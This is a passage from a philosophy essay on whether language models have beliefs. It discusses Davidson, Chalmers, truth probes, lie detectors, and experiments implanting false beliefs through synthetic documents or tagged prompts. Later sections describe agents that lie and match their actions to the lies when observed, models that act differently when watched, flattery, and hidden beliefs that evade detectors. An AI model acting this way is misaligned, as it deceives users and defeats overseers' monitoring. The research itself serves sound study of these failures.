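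Not every state that training produces will have a function. Some of a network's states may be only side effects of something useful, as the noise a heart makes is a side effect of pumping blood. To show that a state has a function, researchers would need evidence that it reduced errors during training. Reading information from the state with a probe afterward doesn't provide that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of why a state has any content at all from why it has one content and not another. The first is easier to answer by appealing to training, since a state that reduces errors in predicting text might be about the text or about the world. Harding adds that developers usually train a model in more than one stage and with different goals, so a state could be useful for one reason at first and for another later.

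Training also differs from evolution in how it treats false alarms. When a network learns to predict text, the usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. Suppose "danger" comes next one time in ten, and a single alternative comes next the rest of the time. A network that always gives "danger" a probability of 90 percent has an average penalty of about 2.08, compared with about 0.33 for one that always gives it 10 percent. Training therefore favors an accurate estimate of the risk over a confident alarm that is usually false.

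Suppose developers train a network to flag chest scans that show a tumor, and penalize a missed tumor fifty times as heavily as a false alarm. The network will learn to flag scans with even a small chance of a tumor, and nine out of ten flagged patients may have no tumor. Training plays the role here that evolution played for the beavers. By Millikan's reasoning, the flag still means that there is a tumor, because flagging a scan reduced the penalty only when there was one.

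Error can last longer in a trained network than in a species. Selection continues in a species, so a signal that is always false will eventually disappear or come to represent something else. Developers, however, often stop changing a network's parameters before they put it to use. If a hospital used such a network to flag disease in scans, and then bought a scanner that left a bright spot on every image, the network might flag thousands of healthy patients and be wrong every time. Its flags would still mean what they meant at the end of training, and they would go on being false until somebody noticed.

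## When a computer could be said to have beliefs

By Millikan's reasoning, a hospital's network that flags healthy patients represents them as ill, but that doesn't settle whether it believes they are ill. Davidson's argument that beliefs must be mostly true applies to the network only if the network has beliefs. In two 1990 papers, both included in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson asked what a computer would need in order to have beliefs.

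### What a conversation leaves out

"Turing's Test" discusses a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 percent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

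Davidson thought that passing Turing's test would not show that a computer thinks. He agreed with Turing that some facts about a body don't matter. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still think his friend was a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. In his version of the test, the interrogator faces a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. He dropped the human competitor because something might think and still be easy to tell apart from a person.

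If the object answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident, so thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought may be the programmer's. If the interrogator asks what barks and the object answers "a dog", we learn that it connects the word "dog" with the word "barks", but not whether it connects either word with dogs. To find out what the object means, the interrogator has to see which things and events prompt its words, and Turing's rules prevent that. Davidson objects that the test hides too much of the object's outward behavior, not that it ignores an inner life.

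Bringing the object into the open would still not be enough. A computer with a camera could be programmed to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view. Davidson gives the example of a person who grew up among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. If she calls a real dog a "dog", she makes a mistake, because her word applies to cogs. So to know what a word means, the interrogator needs to know how the speaker acquired it as well as what prompts it now. We can usually learn enough about a person's history from a brief look, but we have to be told a machine's history or watch the machine long enough to see some of it. Davidson concluded that we could understand an artifact's mind, if it had one, but "it just takes longer".

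### Why one belief needs many

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker, and what we would have to add to a computer to make it one. A person could do without an ordinary birth or ordinary materials, but not without a history. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognize his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson says it has no thoughts, because it has learned nothing from the world.

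This is hard to accept. If the copy walked from the swamp to Davidson's house and opened the refrigerator, we would struggle to explain its behavior without saying it expected to find food there. Anyone who thinks an inborn disposition can give thoughts their content will see the swamp case as a reason to reject the requirement of a history.

Davidson's demand for breadth is easier to defend. A chess program doesn't want to win, he argues, because wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is in any game, of rules, and of activities that people pursue for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with other desires and fade after repeated frustration. Beliefs, too, depend on other beliefs. A computer may tell a traveler that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. It doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday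 is a day of the week. Engineers could add those facts, but each would require others. Davidson says that nothing in a system counts as a belief until the system contains "much of the basic information that people have".

### Representation for a designer and for a device

Until a system reaches that point, Davidson allows that information can be represented in it, but denies that the system has the information. Suppose the airline's computer stores the row "19, Turin, London, 2, 0830". Its designer decided that the fourth entry gives the day, so 2 means Tuesday. If the airline moves the flight to Monday and nobody updates the row, it is false, and travelers who trust it will miss their plane.

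Suppose the designer had decided that the fourth entry gives the terminal instead of the day. The row would have meant something else, but the computer would have stored and printed exactly the same characters. Nothing it does depends on whether 2 is a day or a terminal, so the row represents a day for the designer and the travelers, but not for the computer. By contrast, nobody can turn a man's belief that the flight leaves on Tuesday into one about terminals by redefining a column, because he sets his alarm on Monday night and expects to wake up in London on Wednesday.

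A program specifies which symbols a computer will produce, given the symbols it receives, but not what any of them stand for. Davidson concludes that we can't find out what a device thinks, or whether it thinks, just by understanding its program. He says this doesn't prove that the device's states stand for nothing.

The distinction limits how far an engineer can rely on his argument about true beliefs. A designer decided what the airline's rows mean, as with the wrong dose on the hospital record, so every row could be false.

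Trained networks don't fit clearly into either category. No designer assigned content to the taxi network's activations, but the network lacks the concepts of a street and a taxi, so it falls far short of Davidson's standard for belief. If its states represent corners in Manhattan, as tracking theories would suggest, then a device can have its own representations without having beliefs.

### Missing connections and missing concepts

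Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that thinking about a particular thing often requires causal contact with it, so a robot that came together by chance in a sandstorm couldn't mean Plato by "Plato". But he objects that lacking this contact only deprives the robot of some concepts and doesn't show that it can't think. When someone dreams of a pink elephant, no elephant exists for the dream to be about, but the dreamer still thinks that a four-legged creature is moving around. Kuczynski argues that a brain in a vat could think this too, because a leg is whatever does a certain job for an animal, and one can understand that job without having encountered a leg. He adds that it would be absurd to call such a brain a worse mathematician than its twin with a body.

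The dream example gives him little support, since dreamers acquired their concepts while awake. A defender of Davidson can also ask where a brain in a vat would get the ideas of walking and standing, which it needs to understand what legs are for. Mathematics is the better example, because it is hard to say what contact with the number seven the brain lacks. Davidson would have to answer that mathematical ability alone is too narrow for thought, and he does list finding proofs among the single tasks that are not enough. But that answer doesn't apply to a brain whose mental life is as varied as ours.

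If Kuczynski is right, though, we can no longer argue that an isolated thinker's beliefs must be mostly true. Suppose the simulation contains flying horses, and the brain believes that some four-legged animals fly. If its concepts of legs and flight don't depend on what has caused its thoughts, that belief is about real legs and real flight, and it is false. The brain could have thousands of false beliefs like this.

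### What current systems can offer

Language models have made Davidson's point about the flight computer much weaker. Millière and Buckner note that these models can converse on virtually any topic and have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. A model that can find a flight can also explain what a flight is. But a system can answer questions on many topics without having beliefs about all of them. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions, and then fail when someone rewords them slightly. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else.

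Some systems also connect words with how things look. Chalmers describes a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers found a pattern of activity that responded both to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model's answers kept coming back to the bridge. The link isn't exact, since other bridges can activate the pattern too.

Other systems can act, such as the agents that Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. These agents search the web, write code and send email, and Friedman and Duede count such tools as part of a model's environment. Suppose a woman asks an agent why her accounts don't balance. The agent opens her spreadsheet, reports that row 14 repeats row 13 and deletes the duplicate, after which the totals agree. She can look at the same rows, see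 what prompted the agent's words and watch what it does next. This is very close to the three-way interaction between speaker, interpreter and shared world that Davidson thought Turing's test left out.

It is harder to say whether these systems have the right history. Davidson requires a thought about squid to trace back "somehow" to squid, and he treats exchanging letters as one way of coming to know a person, so he doesn't exclude text as a source. But he denies that a computer can mean dog by "dog" if it has never experienced a dog. Language models have learned a great deal, mostly from people who have experienced dogs. They are less good at continuing to learn. As Friedman and Duede point out, developers freeze a model's parameters, and many models begin each new conversation with no record of the last. A corrected agent may therefore repeat its mistake in a later conversation unless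 it has kept notes.

Davidson held that thinking comes in degrees, as it does in a developing child. By his standards, an agent of this kind has a better claim to beliefs about spreadsheets than about dogs.

### New names and false biographies

Later interpretationists place less weight on history. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the view that language models resemble photocopiers, whose output has meaning only because the originals did. They defend this view for most of what models write, including new sentences, but argue that new names are a problem for it. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name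 seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before.

People introduce names by intending to refer to someone. If a language model has intentions, the same explanation works for the names it introduces. If it has none, those names must get their reference from someone else's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald find problems with relying on those of developers, users or readers. Developers might have built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. A random process might have generated the request, so that no user intended anything. Readers might learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and always comes before rain, but the frog isn't speaking English.

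The example would be more convincing if we knew that the model had settled on Robespierre before describing him. It might instead have added one plausible detail after another until only he fitted. To test this, researchers could stop the text after the statement that Starlight was born in the 18th century and ask a hundred copies of the model who Starlight is. If nearly all of them said Robespierre, that would be evidence of an early choice, whereas answers scattered among a dozen revolutionaries would suggest that the later details had singled him out.

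Lederman and Mahowald's wider argument doesn't depend on this case. As they understand interpretationism, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behavior well, meaning that the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to derive. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then say that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the model's parameters, but it is far easier to do so by supposing that the model believes what it was told.

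The explanation can work as well when the belief is false. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald would stop crediting the model with beliefs about Lu if its answers about Lu became radically inconsistent, and would stop crediting it with any beliefs if its answers became that inconsistent on every subject. They limit only how inconsistent a believer can be, whereas Davidson's principle of charity also limits how much it can get wrong. A model that invented ten thousand careers could therefore still have beliefs on their view, if it kept each career consistent.

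Davidson could reply that "Harvard" refers to Harvard only if the model is right about some things, such as what a university is and where Harvard is. But the same few hundred truths about universities could be enough to give meaning to all ten thousand false claims about careers. On this version of interpretationism, crediting a model with beliefs gives us little reason to trust them.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

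Davidson's interpreter has only behavior as evidence, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about Karl. Chalmers proposes a third version for machines, in which the interpreter knows the system's structure, parameters, activations and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings, and has to work out its beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. He calls this task propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would record these attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

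Chalmers relies on information and use to get from mechanism to content, and both are also among Harding's criteria. Under his information principle, as in tracking theories, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with. Under his use principle, a state represents what it leads the system to deal with. Information explains the content of perception well, but works less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use explains these better but often leaves more than one content possible, so many theories combine the two.

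He illustrates the use principle with an experiment. Researchers located the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome". The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Judged by use, the researchers had given it a false belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who thought the tower was in Rome probably would. The alteration seems to have produced something less than a belief, which fits Davidson's view that a belief needs many connections to others.

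Neither principle requires a system to be mostly right in the conditions where we encounter it. The information principle requires a correlation, but perhaps only during training, and a system can act as consistently on a false representation as on a true one. Chalmers therefore treats a stable wrong answer as a sign of a false belief. He suggests that a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may have no settled belief on the subject.

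Davidson doubted that any description of a mechanism could replace interpretation. He imagines counting sheep while goats slip in among them, and being too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He could correctly list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but he couldn't use the list to work out what animal 13 was. Similarly, we might match each of a machine's past states with a belief and have no rule for the next one. Davidson's reason is that we decide what someone believes partly by asking what it would be reasonable for them to believe, and that nothing in a program corresponds to being reasonable. Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of content, though he expects partial ones. A thought log that remained accurate for states its makers had never examined would be good evidence against Davidson.

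### The same question in different settings

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify a system's attitudes without watching it in varied conditions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, but what a person accepts can change with what is at stake.

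Suppose a model identifies the mushroom in a photograph as edible during a quiz, but as poisonous when a user is about to cook it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so at least one answer doesn't express a settled belief. Friedman and Duede think current techniques for reading a network's activations are too coarse to reveal this difference. They suggest varying the model's instructions, the wording of requests, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

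They support their case with research on electric fish. Biologists had been applying electrical signals across a fish's whole body. They realized only after watching fish hunt that prey produce narrow signals, and that broad ones come mainly from other fish communicating. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The example supports using behavior to guide research on mechanisms, not replacing one with the other. Friedman and Duede note that a system might behave differently when it detects an observer. Varying the setting won't expose such a system if it recognizes every setting as a test, and researchers would then need evidence from inside it.

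### Whose beliefs should come out true

An interpreter normally assumes that people hold true most of what they say, but Davidson distinguishes holding a sentence true from uttering it. A footnote to "Turing's Test" explains that a machine and its interrogator need to hold the same sentences true, not to utter the same ones. An actor who declares on stage that he is the king of Scotland doesn't hold it true, and we can ask him about it after the play. It may be hard to find a time when a language model isn't playing a role, because developers train it to answer as a helpful assistant and users can ask it to answer as almost anyone else.

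By Davidson's standards, a model is a much better candidate for having beliefs than a character it plays. Suppose a model plays a London physician of 1850 and tells a user that bad air spreads cholera. We could attribute this false belief to the physician and not to the model, but the physician has learned nothing from the world and disappears when the conversation ends. Applying charity to characters would also do little to guarantee that their beliefs are true, since a user can ask for one who thinks that fire is cold and stones are food.

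Suppose instead that a user tells the model to answer 100 simple yes-or-no questions wrongly, and it gets all 100 wrong. A system that was only guessing would get about 50 right. To be wrong every time, the model needs some way of telling the right answers from the wrong ones. An interpreter who didn't know about the instruction would have at least three explanations to consider:

- The model sincerely believes 100 falsehoods.
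- The model uses "yes" to mean no and "no" to mean yes.
- The model has the right answers and is giving the wrong ones on purpose.

Charity counts against the explanation that makes every belief false. If the model answers correctly without the instruction, we can also reject the idea that it uses the words differently. So we can extend charity to a system that plays roles, provided we apply it to the beliefs that explain the whole performance and not to the sentences it produces in a role.

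We should explain a model's false answers by a role only if the role predicts something, because otherwise we could excuse every false answer as part of some role. For example, if a model has answered 100 questions wrongly, the hypothesis that it does so on purpose predicts that it will also answer the next one wrongly. If the model were right on some questions and wrong on others, with no pattern anyone could find, the role would explain nothing.

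A model that says what pleases people raises a different difficulty. Suppose one user suggests that an unsigned poem is by Keats, another suggests Shelley, and the model agrees with both. On Chalmers's approach, the model may have no settled belief about who wrote the poem, or it may have one that it conceals from anyone who disagrees. If we asked many times without suggesting an answer and it kept giving the same one, that would favor concealment. In either case, the model has to be right about what each user thinks in order to agree with them. Under the principle of charity, we might then credit it with many true beliefs about the people it talks to, and few or none about poetry.

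Lying is the hardest case, because a liar also hides the fact that it is playing a part. Chalmers notes, as do Friedman and Duede, that a model's account of its reasoning is often inaccurate, so we can't settle the matter by asking the model. Its actions may help. If an agent reports that it has backed up a company's files and then goes to great lengths to avoid deleting the originals, it probably doesn't believe its report. But an agent that matched its actions to its lies whenever it detected an observer would pass this check. Davidson's fully informed interpreter would also know what the agent did when nobody was watching. That interpreter might well find most of the agent's beliefs true, even though the people who relied on its statements would be wrong, because misleading people consistently takes a lot of accurate information.

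## Accuracy as evidence that a language model has beliefs

A lying agent would be easier to catch if researchers could read its beliefs from its activations instead of inferring them from its behavior. To try this, they need some idea of what a belief inside a network would look like. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes an answer. Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activity that seems to mark statements as true or false. In their view, the pattern resembles a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

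- *Accuracy*: the markings are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to be right.
- *Coherence*: the markings fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its denial as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its marking. The pattern should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French."
- *Uniformity*: the same pattern marks truth on every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
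- *Use*: the model relies on the markings to decide what to write. If a researcher switched the marking for "umbrellas keep people dry" to false, the model might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper.

Accuracy is the only condition that requires truth. A model could meet the last three conditions, with markings that are consistent, uniform and useful for deciding what to write, even if it were wrong about nearly everything.

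Herrmann and Levinstein grant that on many theories a believer needs no internal marking of this kind. They look inside language models because the models' behavior is almost entirely text, which gives little evidence of belief. That reason is weaker now that agents edit files and send email, but agents might lie, which is a new reason to look inside.

### Where a model ought to be right

The accuracy condition doesn't require a model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein connect it with Davidson's principle of charity, and point out that an interpreter starts with questions like whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy. Researchers should likewise test a model on settled facts that they can check and that its training should have taught it. This excludes questions like whether people have free will or whether most of us benefit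 from multivitamins, although we might especially like to know what a model thinks about them.

The main reason given for requiring accuracy is that a model's beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. If a network's markings of which claims are true were often wrong, and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling those markings beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable. This would be closer to Lewis's version of charity, and they admit it may be more attractive philosophically. Developers control what a model reads, so they could fill its training text with falsehoods, like Descartes's deceiving demon. The model might then draw sensible conclusions and still be wrong about almost everything. Herrmann and Levinstein call the weaker requirement tenable but prefer accuracy because it is easier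 to test. Anyone can look up where Dortmund is, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. They also prefer accuracy because true beliefs lead to success, which merely reasonable beliefs may not do.

Whether a deceived model would have beliefs doesn't depend on what researchers can easily test. Ease of testing is also less of an advantage when researchers choose the training text themselves, as they do for models trained only on old books. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness might be a better standard for specially trained models.

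False beliefs sometimes explain success too. Sailors could navigate by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. The picture is false, but it gives the right angles, so believing it could help them reach port. A model can also do well on an exam set by whoever deceived it. If its training text and the exam both place Dortmund in Italy, a false belief explains its high score.

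### What belief is and how to find one

Accuracy could be part of what belief is, so that nothing inaccurate counts as a belief. Or it could be a way of finding beliefs, in which case researchers start where a model is probably right and use what they learn there to recognize its errors elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein list accuracy as a requirement, but they also call their focus on true beliefs "a pragmatic starting point" and hope to detect systematically false beliefs later. If accuracy is only a way of finding beliefs, it doesn't limit how many of them can be false. Similarly, a hospital may calibrate a blood test on patients whose diagnosis is certain, even though other people can have the disease without a certain diagnosis.

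Even if the condition is treated as a requirement, it is much weaker than the claim that a mind must be mostly right to represent anything. A model that was right about capital cities and chemical elements and wrong about everything else could meet the condition, if those were the subjects it ought to be right about.

A model's failure is harder to interpret. If a pattern misclassifies half of the chemical elements, the pattern may not be a belief, the model may have false beliefs about chemistry, or chemistry may have been an unsuitable subject for the test. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by deciding in advance which subjects are suitable, for example by counting how often the training text states each fact. If they choose the subjects after seeing the scores, they can make almost any pattern look accurate.

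Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief, unlike something a person merely imagines, is defective whenever it is false. Truth is therefore the standard for beliefs, but someone's beliefs could still be mostly false.

On this view, accuracy isn't enough for belief either. A network trained only on text learns to predict that text. If a simple but false picture of the world helped it do so, the picture would serve the purpose of its training, so truth wouldn't be the standard for the network's states. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a network may have no beliefs, even if its picture of the world happens to be true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could give it beliefs.

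Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favored people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a network tracks truth as a means to prediction and still deny that truth is its standard. But they then need to explain why people have beliefs even though evolution favored reproduction. Perhaps people count as believers because they withdraw claims they discover to be false. Some models also correct themselves, so this explanation wouldn't clearly exclude them.

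### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b. The statements covered seven subjects, including animals, inventions and scientific facts. Probes trained on the other six subjects correctly classified more than 80 percent of the statements about scientific facts.

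They then added "not" to some of the facts, producing statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested the original probes on these statements, and trained new ones on all seven subjects and 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes' training data therefore included the positive version of every statement in the test.

| Layer of the network (out of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts, original probes | Negated facts, new probes |
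|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56th | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52nd | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 percent, because it would have been right only on the statements it had misclassified before "not" was added. The original probes scored between these figures, so whatever they detected was sensitive to "not" but did not consistently reverse when it was added, as truth does.

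Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Many features fit this description. In a list of settled facts, the true statements are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. Checking for coherence doesn't help much to distinguish truth from such features, because what most Westerners believe is also roughly consistent.

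Researchers can easily add negations, but separating truth from popular opinion is harder. A pattern that marks the myth that Napoleon was short as true may be a mistaken belief or an accurate record of popular opinion, and the probe gives the same result in both cases.

Later researchers have partly solved the problem with negation. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and others, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. The classifier relies on the finding that activations contain one direction that tracks truth whether or not the statement contains "not", and another whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears.

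Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four models, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France." In one 32-layer Llama model, probes from layers 4 to 10 sorted true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but reversed the two almost perfectly when the statements were negated. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who probed only the early layers could therefore mistake a feature of the sentence for a judgment about its truth.

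This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers. The cause may have been the older model or their probes, which were small neural networks rather than the simple linear classifiers that Poulis and colleagues used.

Probes still do badly on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to such statements, and merely instructing the model to judge correctness changed the direction that best separated true from false. These failures of uniformity are compatible with the model having beliefs about cities, but they make it risky to use a probe on subjects where nobody has tested it.

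### What true and false labels cannot reveal

Researchers train a truth probe to match labels they supply, so it is circular to use the probe's score to judge how accurate the model is. Suppose a network produces pattern A for every statement it accepts and pattern B for every statement it rejects, and that it is right about only 20 percent of true statements and 20 percent of false ones. The probe then learns to classify B as "true" and scores 80 percent. It would get the same score on a network that was right 80 percent of the time.

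If a network's accuracy is *a*, a probe of this kind scores the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*. A network that was wrong about everything would therefore look perfectly accurate, and if it was wrong half the time, its patterns would seem to represent nothing. Training the probe amounts to an extreme form of charity, since it assigns the patterns whichever meanings make the network look most accurate. The probe's score therefore can't show whether the network is mostly right or mostly wrong.

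Logic offers one way to tell whether A means acceptance or rejection. Someone who accepts "Paris is in Spain and Dortmund is in Italy" should accept both parts. So if A means acceptance, a statement joined by "and" should carry A only when both parts do, but if A means rejection, it should carry A when either part does. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the statements are true, but the check works only if the network handles "and" correctly. Negation alone wouldn't distinguish acceptance from rejection, because it turns each into the other.

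The use condition provides another way to tell whether A or B means acceptance. If switching a statement about umbrellas from A to B makes the model stop recommending umbrellas, A probably means acceptance. Researchers could then find that a network accepts mostly falsehoods, which they couldn't learn from the labels.

Researchers can also train a probe on subjects where the model is probably right, then use it to find out what the model accepts elsewhere. *Social Priors* (2026) describes such an experiment with Qwen3-32B. The researchers found a truth direction using statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations, then applied it unchanged to versions of the model that had each learned to treat one of four rival "worlds" as true. If the direction tracks acceptance, negating a statement should lower its score when the statement belongs to the world that version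 learned, and raise its score when the statement belongs to one of the other three.

Before relying on the direction, the researchers tested it on 200 other statements in 15 models. It ranked a random true statement above a random false one between 94 and nearly 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. But in the median model, a cutoff that let through only 1 percent of false statements let through only half of the true ones.

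This method avoids the circle because the labels for cities don't affect how the probe classifies claims about the rival worlds. But it requires the original model to be right about cities and Spanish words, so charity here is a condition on the researchers' method. If a model were wrong about everything, the researchers would have no subject on which to train the probe this way, but the model might still have beliefs.

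The method also requires the pattern to stay the same when the subject or the model's behavior changes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. He tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested them on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training and contradicted them in their answers. He had checked those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and testing whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

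On these 13 models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. The only detector that still did well was another model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It had an advantage partly because Cooney chose models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

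### Giving a model false beliefs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the falsehood themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Their most successful method was to write a description of a world where the claim was true, have a language model generate 40,000 varied documents from that world, and train Llama on them together with ordinary web pages. They also tried stating the claim in the prompt and editing Llama's parameters directly.

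The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- Some concerned events after the end of the model's original training text, such as Indonesia's withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Some concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Some were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
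- Some contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the altered model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They also told the model that it had just learned something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on documents gave answers that reflected most of the false claims, and they maintained those claims under most of these challenges. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

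We might say that the model has a false belief about cakes, or that it has only learned to produce "450" in certain contexts and represents nothing about baking. The oven code and the maintenance estimate favor the first reading, since the model wasn't directly asked for a cake temperature in either task. To make the second reading more likely, researchers would need to find closely related tasks where the number had no effect, or where it appeared but the model didn't use it in its reasoning.

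Models given the claim only in a prompt also used it in code and estimates, but often gave it up when challenged. A probe trained on general knowledge still classified most claims given in prompts as true and the facts they replaced as false, as it did for claims learned from documents. The probe's classification alone is therefore not good evidence of settled belief.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They gave it 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained probes to separate truth from falsehood across 60 topics, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims as false. They missed all of those about events after the model's original training text, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claims, because one probe responded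 partly to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web pages.

### Whether a false belief needs other beliefs to support it

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant, which fits Davidson's idea that a belief depends on its connections with others. The model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to an eighth, when it really falls to a quarter. A model that answers "an eighth" has produced a definite falsehood. We can identify that false content more easily than we can say whether the model consistently endorses it.

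Such claims may be fragile for another reason. The training text contains far more about gravity than about Dustin Johnson, so it may also contain more that contradicts the absurd claims. To test this, researchers could try to replace two facts that appear equally often in the training text, one with many consequences, such as a law of physics, and one with few, such as a king's date of birth. If the law were harder to replace, that would suggest that fit with other beliefs matters in itself.

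A belief can also fit with other beliefs without being true. Varied documents implanted claims better than paraphrases did, perhaps because they gave more detail about a world in which the claim was true. Further falsehoods about ovens and bakeries supported the belief about cakes. So even if a belief needs support from other beliefs, this experiment doesn't show that those other beliefs must be true.

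Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of support. A model may give similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo then has less support. For a statement *P* that the model believes, they define stability as

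γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of all *x*),

where *x* ranges over the other statements that the model does not reject, and *t* is the lowest probability of truth among the statements it believes. If a belief stays above *t* given 40 of 50 such statements, its stability is 0.8. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers probed the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*."

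Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Dies and colleagues then compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. On average, less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This suggests that a belief's support helps it withstand challenges, though the same statements tended to be fragile in different models, and the wording or the probes might explain part of that. The definition of γ doesn't require *P* or any *x* to be true, so a false belief surrounded by other false beliefs could have a stability of 1.

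### Accepting any fact in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B to believe whatever claim researchers put inside a special tag. They trained it on documents about false claims, each with its claim in the tag, and tested it on new claims. They counted a claim as believed only if the model acted on it without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

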